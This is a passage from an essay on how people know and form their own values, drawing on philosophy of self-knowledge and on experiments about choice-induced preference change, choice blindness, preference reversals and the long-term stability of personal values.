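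Gertler, in *Critical notice of Quassim Cassam, Self-Knowledge for Humans*, agrees with Cassam that people's power to shape their attitudes does not explain how they know them. But she doubts that he has clearly separated trivial from substantial self-knowledge, since he thinks people make mistakes about trivial things too. A customer may order chocolate ice cream and realise, when it comes, that he wanted vanilla. Gertler allows that the two may still differ in that a person's self-image is more likely to get in the way of substantial self-knowledge. The customer probably has no stake in being a chocolate lover, whereas the lawyer may have thought of herself for years as a musician who happens to practise law.

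### What deliberation starts from

In *Knowing One's Own Desires*, Webber (2016) argues that deliberation cannot be the basic way of knowing what one wants. Moran says that people settle what they desire by asking what is desirable, but "desirable" could mean either good or attractive to them. If it means good, the method is unreliable, because people often judge that it would be better to cycle to work and still want to drive. Moran himself accepts that someone can want to do something because it is trivial and disgusting, and acknowledge the desire as their own. If "desirable" means attractive, people have to compare the thing with what they already want, so they must know some of their desires before they deliberate.

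Webber illustrates the danger with Daniel, a character in Sartre's novel *The Age of Reason*. Daniel wants to prove that he is not sentimental, so he decides to drown his cats in the Seine. At the water's edge he finds he cannot do it. He had thought about how his fondness for the cats looked to other people, but had not considered how much he wanted to keep caring for them.

Webber thinks people can learn what they desire without inferring it from their conduct. In his view, desires show in how things appear, much as a person's projects show in how they see a sign on a park lawn, and people can attend to those appearances. Someone who wonders whether to change jobs can ask whether the commute seems arduous and whether a day with her colleagues seems inviting. She is still attending to the world, as Moran recommends, but she is noticing how it already strikes her rather than judging what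 is good.

This seems right about where the lawyer has to begin, since she cannot weigh music against the law without some sense of how each appeals to her. But Webber's argument is about desires, and finding something appealing is not the same as valuing it. A thing can appeal to someone who thinks it worthless. Its appeal can also vary with circumstances, and Carruthers asks how people can tell the feeling a thing gives them from feelings caused by their mood or the weather. A rehearsal may look inviting mainly because the lawyer has had a bad day at work.

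McGeer defends deciding in a different way. She thinks people know their own minds partly because they live up to what they say about themselves. Other people rely on what someone claims to care about and hold her to it. When her conduct doesn't match, she can change it, apologise, or take back what she said. The lawyer who tells her quartet that music comes first has given them a reason to expect her on Thursdays. If she keeps turning up, and minds when she can't, her own efforts will have helped make what she said true. McGeer calls this "maker's knowledge". It explains well why a person's word about her values carries special weight, but the lawyer can't use it to predict which claims she will manage to live up to.

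### Jams and posters

Psychologists have tested whether people choose better when they think about their reasons. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who did not. In another study, 243 students considered which courses to take. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a control group's did.

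Agreement with experts is a doubtful test of what people value. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede this in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, asking what harm there is in preferring a different brand from the experts. They therefore tested whether people stayed happy with their own choices. They showed 43 female students at the University of Virginia five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three that were humorous. About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student then rated the posters and, with nobody watching, chose one to take home. About 25 days later, the researchers reached 40 of the students by telephone and asked whether they had hung the poster, whether they meant to keep it, and how much they now liked it.

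| | Control group | Analysed reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average liking for the art posters (1 to 9) | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average liking for the humorous posters (1 to 9) | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Chose an art poster | 20 of 21 (95%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| Later satisfaction (standardised, overall average 0) | 0.26 | −0.26 |

Wilson and colleagues explain the result by suggesting that people who look for reasons focus on those that are easy to put into words. A woman may like a Monet without knowing why. When she looks for reasons, she may think of a dull colour or a boring haystack, and for a while she adopts the attitude these reasons suggest. Over the following weeks she goes back to seeing pictures as she usually does, and regrets her choice.

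If this is right, it favours a detection view. The students who analysed their reasons rated the poster they were about to choose as highly as the control group rated theirs, so they were not unhappy with it when they decided. If deciding had settled what they liked, they should have kept liking the poster. Their later dissatisfaction suggests that an older preference survived the decision.

The experiment has weaknesses. Among students who chose an art poster, those who had analysed their reasons also seem to have been less satisfied later, which is odd if analysis caused dissatisfaction by leading people to the wrong poster. The groups were small, so the result needs replication with many more people. *Thinking too much or too little* (Tordesillas and Chaiken, 1999) used a modified version of Wilson and Schooler's procedure to re-examine the mechanisms behind the earlier finding on courses.

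A deliberative theorist can object that the students were not deliberating in Moran's sense. The researchers asked them to explain feelings they already had, and Moran never claimed that people are good at answering such questions about their own minds. He would have them ask what would be worth having on the wall. The distinction is fair, but it may make little difference in practice. "The haystack is boring" answers Moran's question as naturally as the researchers', and a person who can't put the picture's real merits into words will leave them out either way.

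The theorist can better reply that a liking differs from a value. The students had no commitment to their posters once they got home. If the lawyer decides that music is worth more of her life, she can keep returning to her reasons and use each week of practice to confirm or correct them. She also knows far more about music than most students know about painting. Wilson and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, while knowledgeable people did not. She may therefore be fairly safe in analysing why she loves the cello, but she is more likely to mislead herself about a professional musician's life, which she knows little about.

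### Attachments and principles

Looking and deciding seem to suit different values, though not perfectly. An attachment to a person or thing consists largely of feelings that people cannot start or stop by deciding to. Marcel reasoned his way to a false conclusion about Albertine, much as Daniel did about his cats. Someone who wants to know whether she has such an attachment can pay attention to what she misses and what she dreads.

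Deciding plays a larger part when the value is a principle. Benn could have answered much of his question by working out whether socialism was right, because being a socialist partly means accepting its claims and holding oneself to them. He would still have needed to check his feelings and conduct, for the same reason as the man who professes racial equality. People who are taking up something new have little to check. A woman who has just joined a choir may have no pattern of feeling about singing yet. If she asks whether she values it, she may have to decide whether to give it a chance and look again in a year.

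The lawyer's question has parts of each kind. She can find out that she loves the cello, and her friends could probably have told her. How large a place it should have in her life depends on what music and the law are worth and what she owes other people, and she can't settle that by examining her feelings. If she chooses music, she will have to look again, because how she feels about routine practice in her second year may show her something she could not have known when she decided.

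## Whether choosing changes what people value

Suppose the lawyer leaves her firm and two years later loves music more than she did when she resigned. She may have learned from the work how much music already mattered to her, or the choice itself may have made it matter more. Her memory is a poor guide, because in either case she may feel that she loved music this much all along. Psychologists have tried to separate these explanations for about seventy years, mostly by having people choose between things like posters, snacks and faces.

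### Rating, choosing and rating again

Jack Brehm introduced the standard experiment, the free-choice design, in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate all the items again. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) explains that people in later studies tended to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected item lower. Psychologists took this widening gap, or "spread", as evidence of choice-induced preference change, in which choosing an option makes people like it more and rejecting it makes them like it less.

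Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance offers one explanation of how choosing could change what people value. If someone picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, whatever she likes about vanilla conflicts with her choice. She finds the conflict unpleasant and reduces it by coming to like chocolate more and vanilla less.

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory says that people often infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, much as they would infer a stranger's. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) describe a shopper who cannot tell whether she likes a brand of shampoo. She remembers buying it before and concludes that she must like it, forgetting that she was in a rush that day or that the shampoo was on promotion. She is learning about herself from evidence, as in Cassam's account of self-knowledge, but the evidence is misleading.

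Festinger held that people change an existing preference to fit what they did, whereas Bem thought they may have had only a vague preference, or none, until they inferred one from their behaviour.

### A spread without any change

*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that Brehm's design would produce a spread even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a man rates two posters 5 out of 10, but he really likes the first at 5.5 and the second at 4.5. He chooses the one he likes more 80% of the time, and when he rates both again after choosing, his ratings are accurate.

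He later rates the first poster 1 point above the second, whichever one he chose. The chosen poster is therefore 1 point ahead in the 80% of cases where he chooses the first, and 1 point behind in the 20% where he chooses the second. On average, it is ahead by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1, or 0.6 points. Since his first ratings were equal, the experiment records a spread of 0.6, although he likes both posters exactly as much as before.

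The spread appears because his first ratings were inaccurate and his choice provided information that they lacked. If he had rated the posters 5.5 and 4.5 from the start, there would be no spread, and if he had chosen by tossing a coin, the average spread would also be zero. Chen and Risen proved the general result for people with stable preferences, assuming only that ratings and choices both depend partly on preferences and that ratings are imperfect.

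The same problem affected an experiment with four-year-olds. Researchers let each child choose between two stickers the child had rated equally, and then between the rejected sticker and a third with the same rating. Only 37% of the children took the sticker they had rejected, compared with 53% in a control group that had made no first choice. Chen and Risen explain the low figure with the example of an apple, a banana and a cherry. Of the six ways to rank them, three put the apple above the banana, and two of those three also put the cherry above the banana. So a child who has chosen the apple over the banana should choose the banana over the cherry only about a third of the time, even if the child's tastes never change.

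To measure how much of the spread comes from the choice itself, Chen and Risen had University of Chicago students rank fifteen art prints twice. Half of the students chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and half chose after it. In the group that chose afterwards, the choice could not have caused any spread between the rankings. In the first study, students made twelve choices and knew they would receive one of the chosen prints as a poster. In the second, they knew they would receive whichever print they chose.

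| Average spread, in ranks | Chose before the second ranking | Chose after the second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First study (80 students) | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second study (100 students) | 1.94 | 0.94 |

In the first study, the two groups did not differ significantly. In the second, the difference was larger but fell just short of statistical significance. Much of what the old design would have counted as an effect of choosing was therefore present before anyone chose. These results left open whether choosing also had a smaller effect.

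### What remains after the correction

Later research suggests that choosing does change what people value. Izuma and Murayama combined four early studies that corrected for the problem and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, less than half the 0.61 reported in an earlier analysis of uncorrected studies. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no evidence that selective publication explained it. That effect is modest but hard to dismiss as an artifact of measurement.

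Some experimenters avoid the problem by ensuring that people's choices cannot reflect their preferences. Izuma and Murayama describe a study in which Tali Sharot and colleagues told participants that the names of two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to read, and asked them to choose anyway. The screen showed meaningless strings of letters. Participants later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had picked. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* notes that this happened only when they believed the choice was their own, not a computer's.

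Sharot's team also reported preference changes that lasted three years. Izuma and Murayama doubt this finding because the comparison relied on choices people made three years after the first session, and those may have reflected their preferences more or less accurately than the original choices.

Alós-Ferrer and Granic found no effect when people chose between lotteries with real payouts. One lottery offered a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50. Some participants first chose between this lottery and an obviously worse one, such as one paying £4.50 instead of £4.70 at the same odds. Others chose between the original and an obviously better one. Nearly everyone took the better lottery, so the researchers could randomly assign people to accept or reject the original without deceiving them. Participants then compared the original with a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly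 worse, such as a 38% chance of £3.70 and otherwise £1.70.

Each person made eight comparisons of this second kind. Those who had earlier accepted the original lotteries chose them 6.05 times on average, compared with 6.02 times for those who had rejected them. The main analysis covered 586 people, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance. Alós-Ferrer and Granic conclude that merely having chosen something has no effect or a negligible one, at least for economic decisions under risk.

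The result conflicts less with the findings of Enisman's team than it may seem to. Dissonance theory predicts a change when the rejected option had some appeal, and an obviously worse lottery has none. Self-perception can also explain the difference. Someone who thinks she has unconsciously picked Lisbon may conclude that she must be drawn to Lisbon, but someone who takes £4.70 over £4.50 knows why and learns nothing about her tastes. Alós-Ferrer and Granic acknowledge that they did not test choices involving trade-offs. The lawyer's choice involves many, so their result provides little evidence about her.

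Infants also seem to show the effect. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports seven experiments with 189 infants who could not yet talk. The infants came to avoid options they had not chosen, and the researchers ruled out attraction to novelty and existing preferences as explanations. If that is right, the effect does not require a developed idea of oneself. This makes an elaborate version of Bem's theory less plausible, because an infant is unlikely to reason that she must dislike the toy she left behind. Adults may still reason this way, though, and more than one process could produce the same change in ratings.

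### Changing one's mind before choosing

Festinger and Bem both place the change after the choice, but it may begin while people are still deciding. In *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, Lee and Holyoak (2023) asked 178 people to rate snacks, choose between pairs of them and rate them again. Some participants also rated both snacks on sliders while each pair was on the screen, before they reported a choice. The two snacks' ratings were already further apart than at first. In the final ratings, the gap had shrunk but not disappeared.

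Where the ratings moved further apart, people chose faster and more confidently, which suggests that the change helped them decide. The experiment shows that the ratings began to move apart before people reported their choices, but it cannot show exactly when they decided. Someone might silently settle on the crisps and then adjust the sliders to match.

Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, explain how deliberation could change what a person values. In a sequential-sampling model, a person considers evidence for each option bit by bit until the evidence favors one option strongly enough. Suppose someone gives a chocolate bar and an orange the same high rating, mainly because both taste good. When she has to choose between them, she can't decide by taste, so she thinks about health and takes the orange. Later she rates the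 orange higher because health is still on her mind.

Lee and Pezzulo argue that if deliberation only gave people a clearer view of fixed values, any spread would come from random error in the ratings. They cite an earlier analysis which found that ratings made after a choice contained more information relevant to that choice than ratings made before it. Random error alone should not produce this difference, so people seem to add considerations they had left out at first.

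Yet bringing in a new consideration need not create a value. The person presumably cared about her health before she compared the two snacks, though the weight she gives it against taste may be new. Similarly, comparing a musician's week with a solicitor's might make the lawyer notice how much she values control over her own time. She would be discovering a concern she already had, but its weight in the decision might not have been fixed before the comparison.

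Preferences can also drift from one choice to the next. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people first said how much they would pay, up to $3, for each of 60 snacks, and then made 210 choices between pairs. They chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time. When a pair came up twice, they were less likely to repeat their choice if they had made many other choices in between.

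The researchers could predict choices better by assuming that each choice raised the value of the chosen snack by about 18 cents and lowered the value of the rejected one by the same amount. They think the choice itself may not cause the whole change. Seeing chips may remind someone that she wants salt, and that desire may then affect several choices in a row. These values are therefore closer to passing wants, such as the longing for the cello that a lawyer might briefly feel after a bad client dinner, than to anything Scheffler would count as valuing.

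### Defending a choice one did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues separated choosing from believing that one has chosen. In their first experiment, published in 2005, people looked at two photographs of faces and pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but sometimes used a card trick to hand over the other one. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some people gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected. The researchers call this choice blindness.

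Choice blindness occurs with food and drink as well as photographs. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) switched jams and teas that shoppers had just chosen. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested whether these mistakes affect later preferences by showing 40 people the same pairs of faces twice. People repeated their original choice 93% of the time when the researchers had not swapped the faces, but only 57% of the time after a swap, and 44% when they had not noticed the swap.

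The comparison between swapped and unswapped pairs avoids Chen and Risen's problem, because people's preferences did not determine which pairs the researchers swapped. The figure for unnoticed swaps is harder to interpret, since people may miss a swap because they have little preference between the faces. The researchers also checked whether people had just become used to the face they were handed. When people looked at a rejected face for ten seconds without any trick, they returned to their first choice 78% of the time, significantly more often than after a swap.

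Johansson and colleagues conclude that believing one has made a choice matters more than making one. They prefer Bem's explanation to Festinger's, partly because in other work people's pupils widened when they noticed a swap but not when they missed one. Those who missed it showed no sign of surprise, so they were probably not trying to relieve a conflict. *The right face at the wrong place* lists further possibilities, including memory and a wish to be consistent.

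Political attitudes are closer to values than judgements about faces are. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked 140 people in Sweden to mark how far they agreed with statements about health care, education and the environment. A tablet then moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. When people went over their answers with the experimenter, they accepted about half of the altered ones as their own.

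The change partly lasted. Later in the session, people's answers on the altered issues had moved about 13 points on a 100-point scale towards the false answer, compared with unaltered issues. A week later the difference was about 5 points. The shift was much larger on issues where people had accepted the false answer. Of those answers, 41% were still on the opposite side of the scale after a week, compared with 12% on unaltered issues. But people with weaker views were more likely to accept a false answer, and weaker views may also drift more, so the 13- and 5-point shifts are a safer guide to what the manipulation caused.

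Strandberg and colleagues also had half the participants give reasons for their answers. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who gave reasons for it shifted their views further towards it, and a second experiment with 232 people confirmed this. Some of the lawyer's convictions about why she left the firm might therefore come from explaining herself to friends.

People who miss a swap don't always adopt the attitude that goes with it. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, 20% of the responses from people who missed a swap implied a significant change in preference, while 62% kept to the original preference. Strandberg's team found some change after a week, but they report that an earlier study with faces, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found an effect at first and none a week later.

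### From snacks to ways of living

A higher rating for an orange is weak evidence about values, because it does not show that the person would be disappointed if oranges disappeared from the shops, or would rearrange an evening to get one. The free-choice design also usually offers people two things they like about equally, and often only mildly. The students choosing between their seventh and ninth favourite prints had little at stake, while the lawyer has spent decades on both music and the law.

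Strong attitudes seem harder to shift. In Strandberg's first experiment, people were most likely to correct a false answer when their original view was both extreme and confident. Persuading the lawyer that she had never cared about the cello would probably be very difficult. Her ranking of music against the law could be easier to influence, because she is less sure of it. But interest in the subject may not protect people, since those more involved in politics were no better at correcting the false answers.

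Real decisions might also have larger effects than laboratory ones. The lawyer would make her choice again every week, give reasons for it many times, and spend years practising. But she would also become a better player, meet other musicians and learn what the work is like. If she came to love music more, it would be very hard to tell how much of the change came from choosing it. People also don't always stay happy with what they choose, as Wilson and colleagues found in their poster experiment.

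Whether such a change counts as creation, learning or error depends on what caused it. In Chen and Risen's control group, the second ranking and the later choice just gave more information about what people already liked, so the spread there is neither creation nor error. The person who remembers that oranges are healthy has learned something, or at least attended to something she had neglected.

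Sharot's participants learned nothing about the holiday destinations from choosing, because their choices were unrelated to the destinations. Choosing, or believing they had chosen, therefore created their extra liking. But that liking depended on the false belief that the choice had expressed an unconscious preference. People who defend a swapped face or a reversed political answer are similarly mistaken about what they chose earlier. Researchers could test whether people have made the new attitude their own by telling them about the trick and seeing whether they keep the attitude.

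Liking something more after choosing it need not involve a mistake. If a traveller knowingly tosses a coin between Lisbon and Porto and then begins to look forward to Lisbon, she has no false belief. She would be mistaken only if she concluded that she had always preferred Lisbon, or that it must be the better city. Choosing can therefore give people new likings, but this differs greatly from Sartre's radical choice, because the adults in these experiments already had tastes and concerns to draw on.

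After two years as a musician, the lawyer could genuinely love the cello even if leaving the firm had strengthened that love. But her stronger love would not prove that she chose correctly, because she might have grown fonder of the law if she had stayed at the firm. This is true whether love gives music its worth, as Frankfurt thinks, or responds to a worth that music already has.

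## Whether values are there before anyone asks

Experiments on choice usually begin by asking people to rate things, which assumes that they have something to report. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff questioned that assumption in his 1991 article *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (Elicitation means getting people to state or show what they prefer or value.) He described a range of possibilities, from people having an articulated value for every question, so that a researcher only has to ask clearly, to people having a few basic values and having to work out the rest when a question comes up.

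Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, take a position near the second end. They argue that people cannot know what they want in every situation, so they have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. People form a constructed preference when they have to answer or choose, instead of reading it off a ranking they already had. The lawyer may have known for years that she cares about her independence, her children and doing difficult things well, but she probably has no stored answer to an orchestra's offer of a two-year contract at a third of her salary.

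In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic borrows a comparison with three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, just as people might report their values with some bias. The second calls them as they are, just as people might know their values the way they know the multiplication table. The third says that pitches "ain't nothing till I call them", just as values might not exist until someone asks about them. Slovic thinks the evidence favours the third view. Simon (2008) reports a similar contrast from other researchers, who compare forming a preference to architecture rather than archaeology.

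### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The best-known evidence for construction comes from gambling. On the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets like this one:

| | If they won | If they lost | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 12 chips (11 chances in 12) | −24 chips (1 chance in 12) | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 79 chips (2 chances in 12) | −5 chips (10 chances in 12) | 9 chips |

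Players first chose between a safer bet and a long shot, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot. If choices and prices both show how much someone values a bet, these people valued each bet more than the other.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, predicted such reversals from the way people handle the two tasks. Someone who prices a bet starts with the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little. Someone who chooses between bets has no such starting point, so the size of the prize matters less. In their first experiment, 173 students made choices and set selling prices for imaginary bets. Their prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 more than the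 bets' expected value, while their prices for the safer bets were about right. Every time they chose the safer bet, 127 of the students reversed their preference by setting a higher price on the long shot.

Students who reversed had rated their original preference as strongly as students who did not, so indifference does not explain this result. Carelessness does not explain it either, because reversals persisted in a further experiment in which 14 students played for real money, made each choice three times and heard their earlier answers before giving a final one. When they had chosen the safer bet, they still put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time. When they had chosen the long shot, they made the opposite reversal, which the theory did not predict, only 11% of the time.

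Economists had reason to worry, since their theories assume that people have a ranking and choose whatever is highest on it. David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They dealt with thirteen possible objections, including that participants might behave oddly because psychologists were running the study. To their surprise, the reversals continued.

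A reversal could mean that people's preferences run in a circle, or that the two ways of asking produce different answers. According to Slovic, a 1990 experiment he ran with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman traced 10% of reversals to circular preferences and 90% to the way of asking. They attributed this to people giving more weight to features that match the form of the answer, so a question about price draws attention to money. With non-monetary prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

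The effect also occurs without gambling. In the same research, 74% of people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, but 75% put a higher price on the later payment. Similarly, the lawyer may give her salary more weight if a friend asks how large a pay cut she would accept to play full time than if the friend asks which life she would choose.

The gamblers still had values to report. Presumably they all preferred larger prizes and better odds. But they seem to have lacked a fixed rate for trading prizes against odds, and the form of the question influenced which rate they used. Baker thinks a person's own verdict can fill this kind of gap.

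### Practice and arbitrary prices

Plott later offered a different account, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to this hypothesis, people have settled tastes but need experience before their choices express them. A gambler who makes contradictory choices on his first evening would then be like a newcomer to wine who cannot yet tell which bottle he prefers.

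Some results fit Plott's hypothesis. Slovic reports that two teams of researchers eventually eliminated reversals in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and were penalised heavily for inconsistency. But the penalties may simply teach people to be consistent. To show that practice uncovers a taste, researchers would have to start people off with different questions and find that they arrive at the same answer. Plott acknowledges in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* that direct tests can reject the theory of rational behaviour that his hypothesis protects, and says that economists keep the theory because no alternative accomplishes as much.

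Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) showed how people could be consistent without having a settled taste. They had students treat the last two digits of their social security number as a price and say whether they would pay it for various products. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those with high numbers offered considerably more, yet nearly everyone offered more for a keyboard than for a trackball. Their sense of which product was better seems to have been there already, while the arbitrary number helped set the amount. Later replications found weaker effects, so the experiment is better evidence that an arbitrary number can change what people offer than that the change is usually large.

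People also face many questions they cannot practise answering. *Valuing Environmental Resources*, by Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, discusses surveys that try to put a price on things most people have never bought, such as wetlands and groundwater. Critics say these surveys leave out important information and measure what people intend rather than what they do. Fischhoff (2005) treats answering such a question as articulating a specific value from more general ones. The lawyer's question is also unfamiliar, because she cannot change careers twenty times and compare the results.

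The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson thinks that research on how preferences are constructed has neglected what he calls inherent preferences. He holds that a person can be disposed to like something before encountering it, and that this disposition partly determines how they react when they do. This is plausible, since one person may be moved by the first cello suite they hear while another is not, and the way they are asked about it doesn't explain the difference. But a disposition to like cello music is not a personal value, because someone who has never heard a cello does not yet care about its music.

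### Priorities that last

Research on broad values provides evidence of something more stable. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten types, including security, achievement, self-direction and benevolence, which is concern for people close to oneself. In one of his questionnaires, people read short descriptions of others, such as someone who thinks it is important to be very successful, and say how much each person resembles them.

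Researchers have given questionnaires on these values to the same people years apart. They usually report rank-order stability, which is the correlation between people's earlier and later positions relative to one another on a value. It is 1 if people keep the same order and 0 if their earlier positions do not help to predict their later ones. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues followed 270 people in their twenties for eight years (*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*). Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed a Dutch sample for twelve years (*Individual and generational value change in an adult population*). Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) compared Australians' answers two years apart (*A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*).

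| Study | People | Interval | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vecchione and colleagues | 270, aged 20 to 28 | First four years | 0.69 |
| | | Next four years | 0.77 |
| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599, aged 16 to 84 | Twelve years | 0.44 |
| Lake and colleagues | 2,875, aged 18 to 75 | Two years | 0.55 |

The studies used different questionnaires and age groups, so the differences between them are hard to interpret. Comparing the Dutch figures with each other is more informative. The average correlation was 0.53 over one year and 0.44 over twelve. If people's priorities had been drifting steadily, it should have fallen much further. More likely, each answer combines a lasting priority with a good deal of variation from one occasion to the next. If real change in one year is negligible, 0.53 is about the highest correlation this questionnaire could show, and the twelve-year figure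 is 83% of that. Some of the variation probably comes from careless answering, but some may be construction, since a person who works out afresh how much she values security will not always reach the same answer.

People's values can change a lot even when rank-order stability is high. If everyone's rating of security rose by the same amount, the correlation between their earlier and later ratings would still be 1. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) found something similar among German peace activists followed for 18 years. The activists largely kept their order relative to one another, but their average rating of conservation (social order, politeness and respect for tradition) rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale. In a representative German sample covering 26 years, about half of the variation in answers was between people and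 half was within the same person over time.

Rank-order stability also compares people with one another, whereas the lawyer wants to know what comes first in her own life. She could remain more ambitious than her brother for decades while friendship overtook ambition for both of them. The order of values within one person is more relevant to her question, and Leijen and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.61 between people's own rankings in 2008 and 2020, with the youngest generation lowest at 0.48. Even this overstates how much of what is distinctive about a person's ranking persists, because most people put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, found that the corresponding correlation dropped from 0.66 to 0.45 when they counted only how each person's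 ranking differed from the typical one.

The values that matter most to people seem to be the most stable. Lake and colleagues had participants repeatedly pick the most and least important of five values. Answers given two years apart were only weakly related (0.25) among people who gave little importance to power over resources, but very strongly related (0.92) among those who gave it high importance. The pattern held for most of the 20 values measured, with benevolence among the exceptions. Lake and colleagues suggest that people act more often on the values that matter to them, which strengthens those values further. If so, people produce part of this stability by how they live.

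These studies may measure only a stable habit of self-description. A person who has called herself a free spirit since university might keep ticking the same boxes even if she has come to care about other things. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* provides some evidence against this. Over three years, other people's reports of a person's values were no less stable than the person's own. Friends can also hold on to an outdated impression, but it is harder to dismiss both kinds of report than self-reports alone.

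### What twins can show

People could still have chosen their lasting values when they were young and then kept them. Twin studies can help test this because identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in their values than fraternal twins, genes probably explain part of the difference between people. Heritability is the share of those differences that genes account for. A simple estimate of it is twice the gap between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If those correlations were 0.5 and 0.3, the estimate would be 2 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 0.4.

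*Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of the published twin studies on values, found that identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins on most values. The significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, too wide a range to support any single figure. Growing up in the same family generally mattered less than genes, and experiences that twins did not share contributed to every value. Knafo and Spinath found genetic influence in children too. In *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, they studied 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 and estimated heritability at 34% for values concerning openness to change versus conservation, and at 49% for those concerning other people's welfare versus one's own success.

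These estimates describe differences within a population, so they do not show that anyone was born valuing tradition. Genes may influence how cautious or sociable a child is, and the child may then come to value whatever suits that temperament. Even so, people would not form their values from nothing, because their temperament would already make some values more likely than others.

### From lasting priorities to a new case

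The evidence for construction and the evidence for stability mostly concern different things. A gambler who cares about security at 25 may still care about it at 33 without knowing how to price an unfamiliar bet. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into layers: passing wants, practical goals, longer commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values. It describes the abstract values as relatively persistent, and as guiding choices without fully determining them.

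On this picture, the lawyer would ask how the orchestra's offer bears on priorities she already has. Self-direction seems to favour accepting it, though an orchestral player may control less of her week than a lawyer does. Her children's welfare counts against the pay cut, but perhaps also against another ten years of late evenings. Each step depends on what she notices and how she describes it. She could make mistakes, such as overlooking the rehearsal schedule, or she could reason well and find that her priorities allow either answer.

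Street's constructivism fits this well because it allows that the lawyer can be wrong about the offer by her own standards. Where her standards don't settle the matter, a view on which values are partly made, such as Taylor's or Baker's, explains how describing her situation could help to settle it.

The experiments are a bigger problem for Frankfurt's view that a man torn between success and peace of mind can find out which he loves more. The reversals suggest that there may be no answer for him to find, and that which one he favours might depend on how he puts the question. Frankfurt can fairly reply that love is much deeper than a preference between bets, but he would also need evidence that people's loves have a definite order.

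Radical choice fits the long-term studies poorly. If people created their basic values by choices that rested on nothing, it would be surprising for identical twins to have more similar values than fraternal twins. Beauvoir's version of existentialism fits better, since on her account people engrain their projects by acting on them, much as Lake and colleagues suggest. None of this research tests whether music has worth of its own, because it measures what people value and not whether they are right to value it.

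Neither body of evidence fully covers the lawyer's love of the cello. It is too specific for questionnaires about broad values such as self-direction or benevolence to capture. After decades of playing, she also knows it far better than she would a casino bet, and hardly has to construct it when a friend asks. But she has never had to work out how much salary or security she would give up for it. She could ask herself one week what pay she would need to stay at the firm, and another week which life she would choose. If her answers conflict, she probably hasn't yet settled how much the money should count.

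## What believing that passions are found does to people

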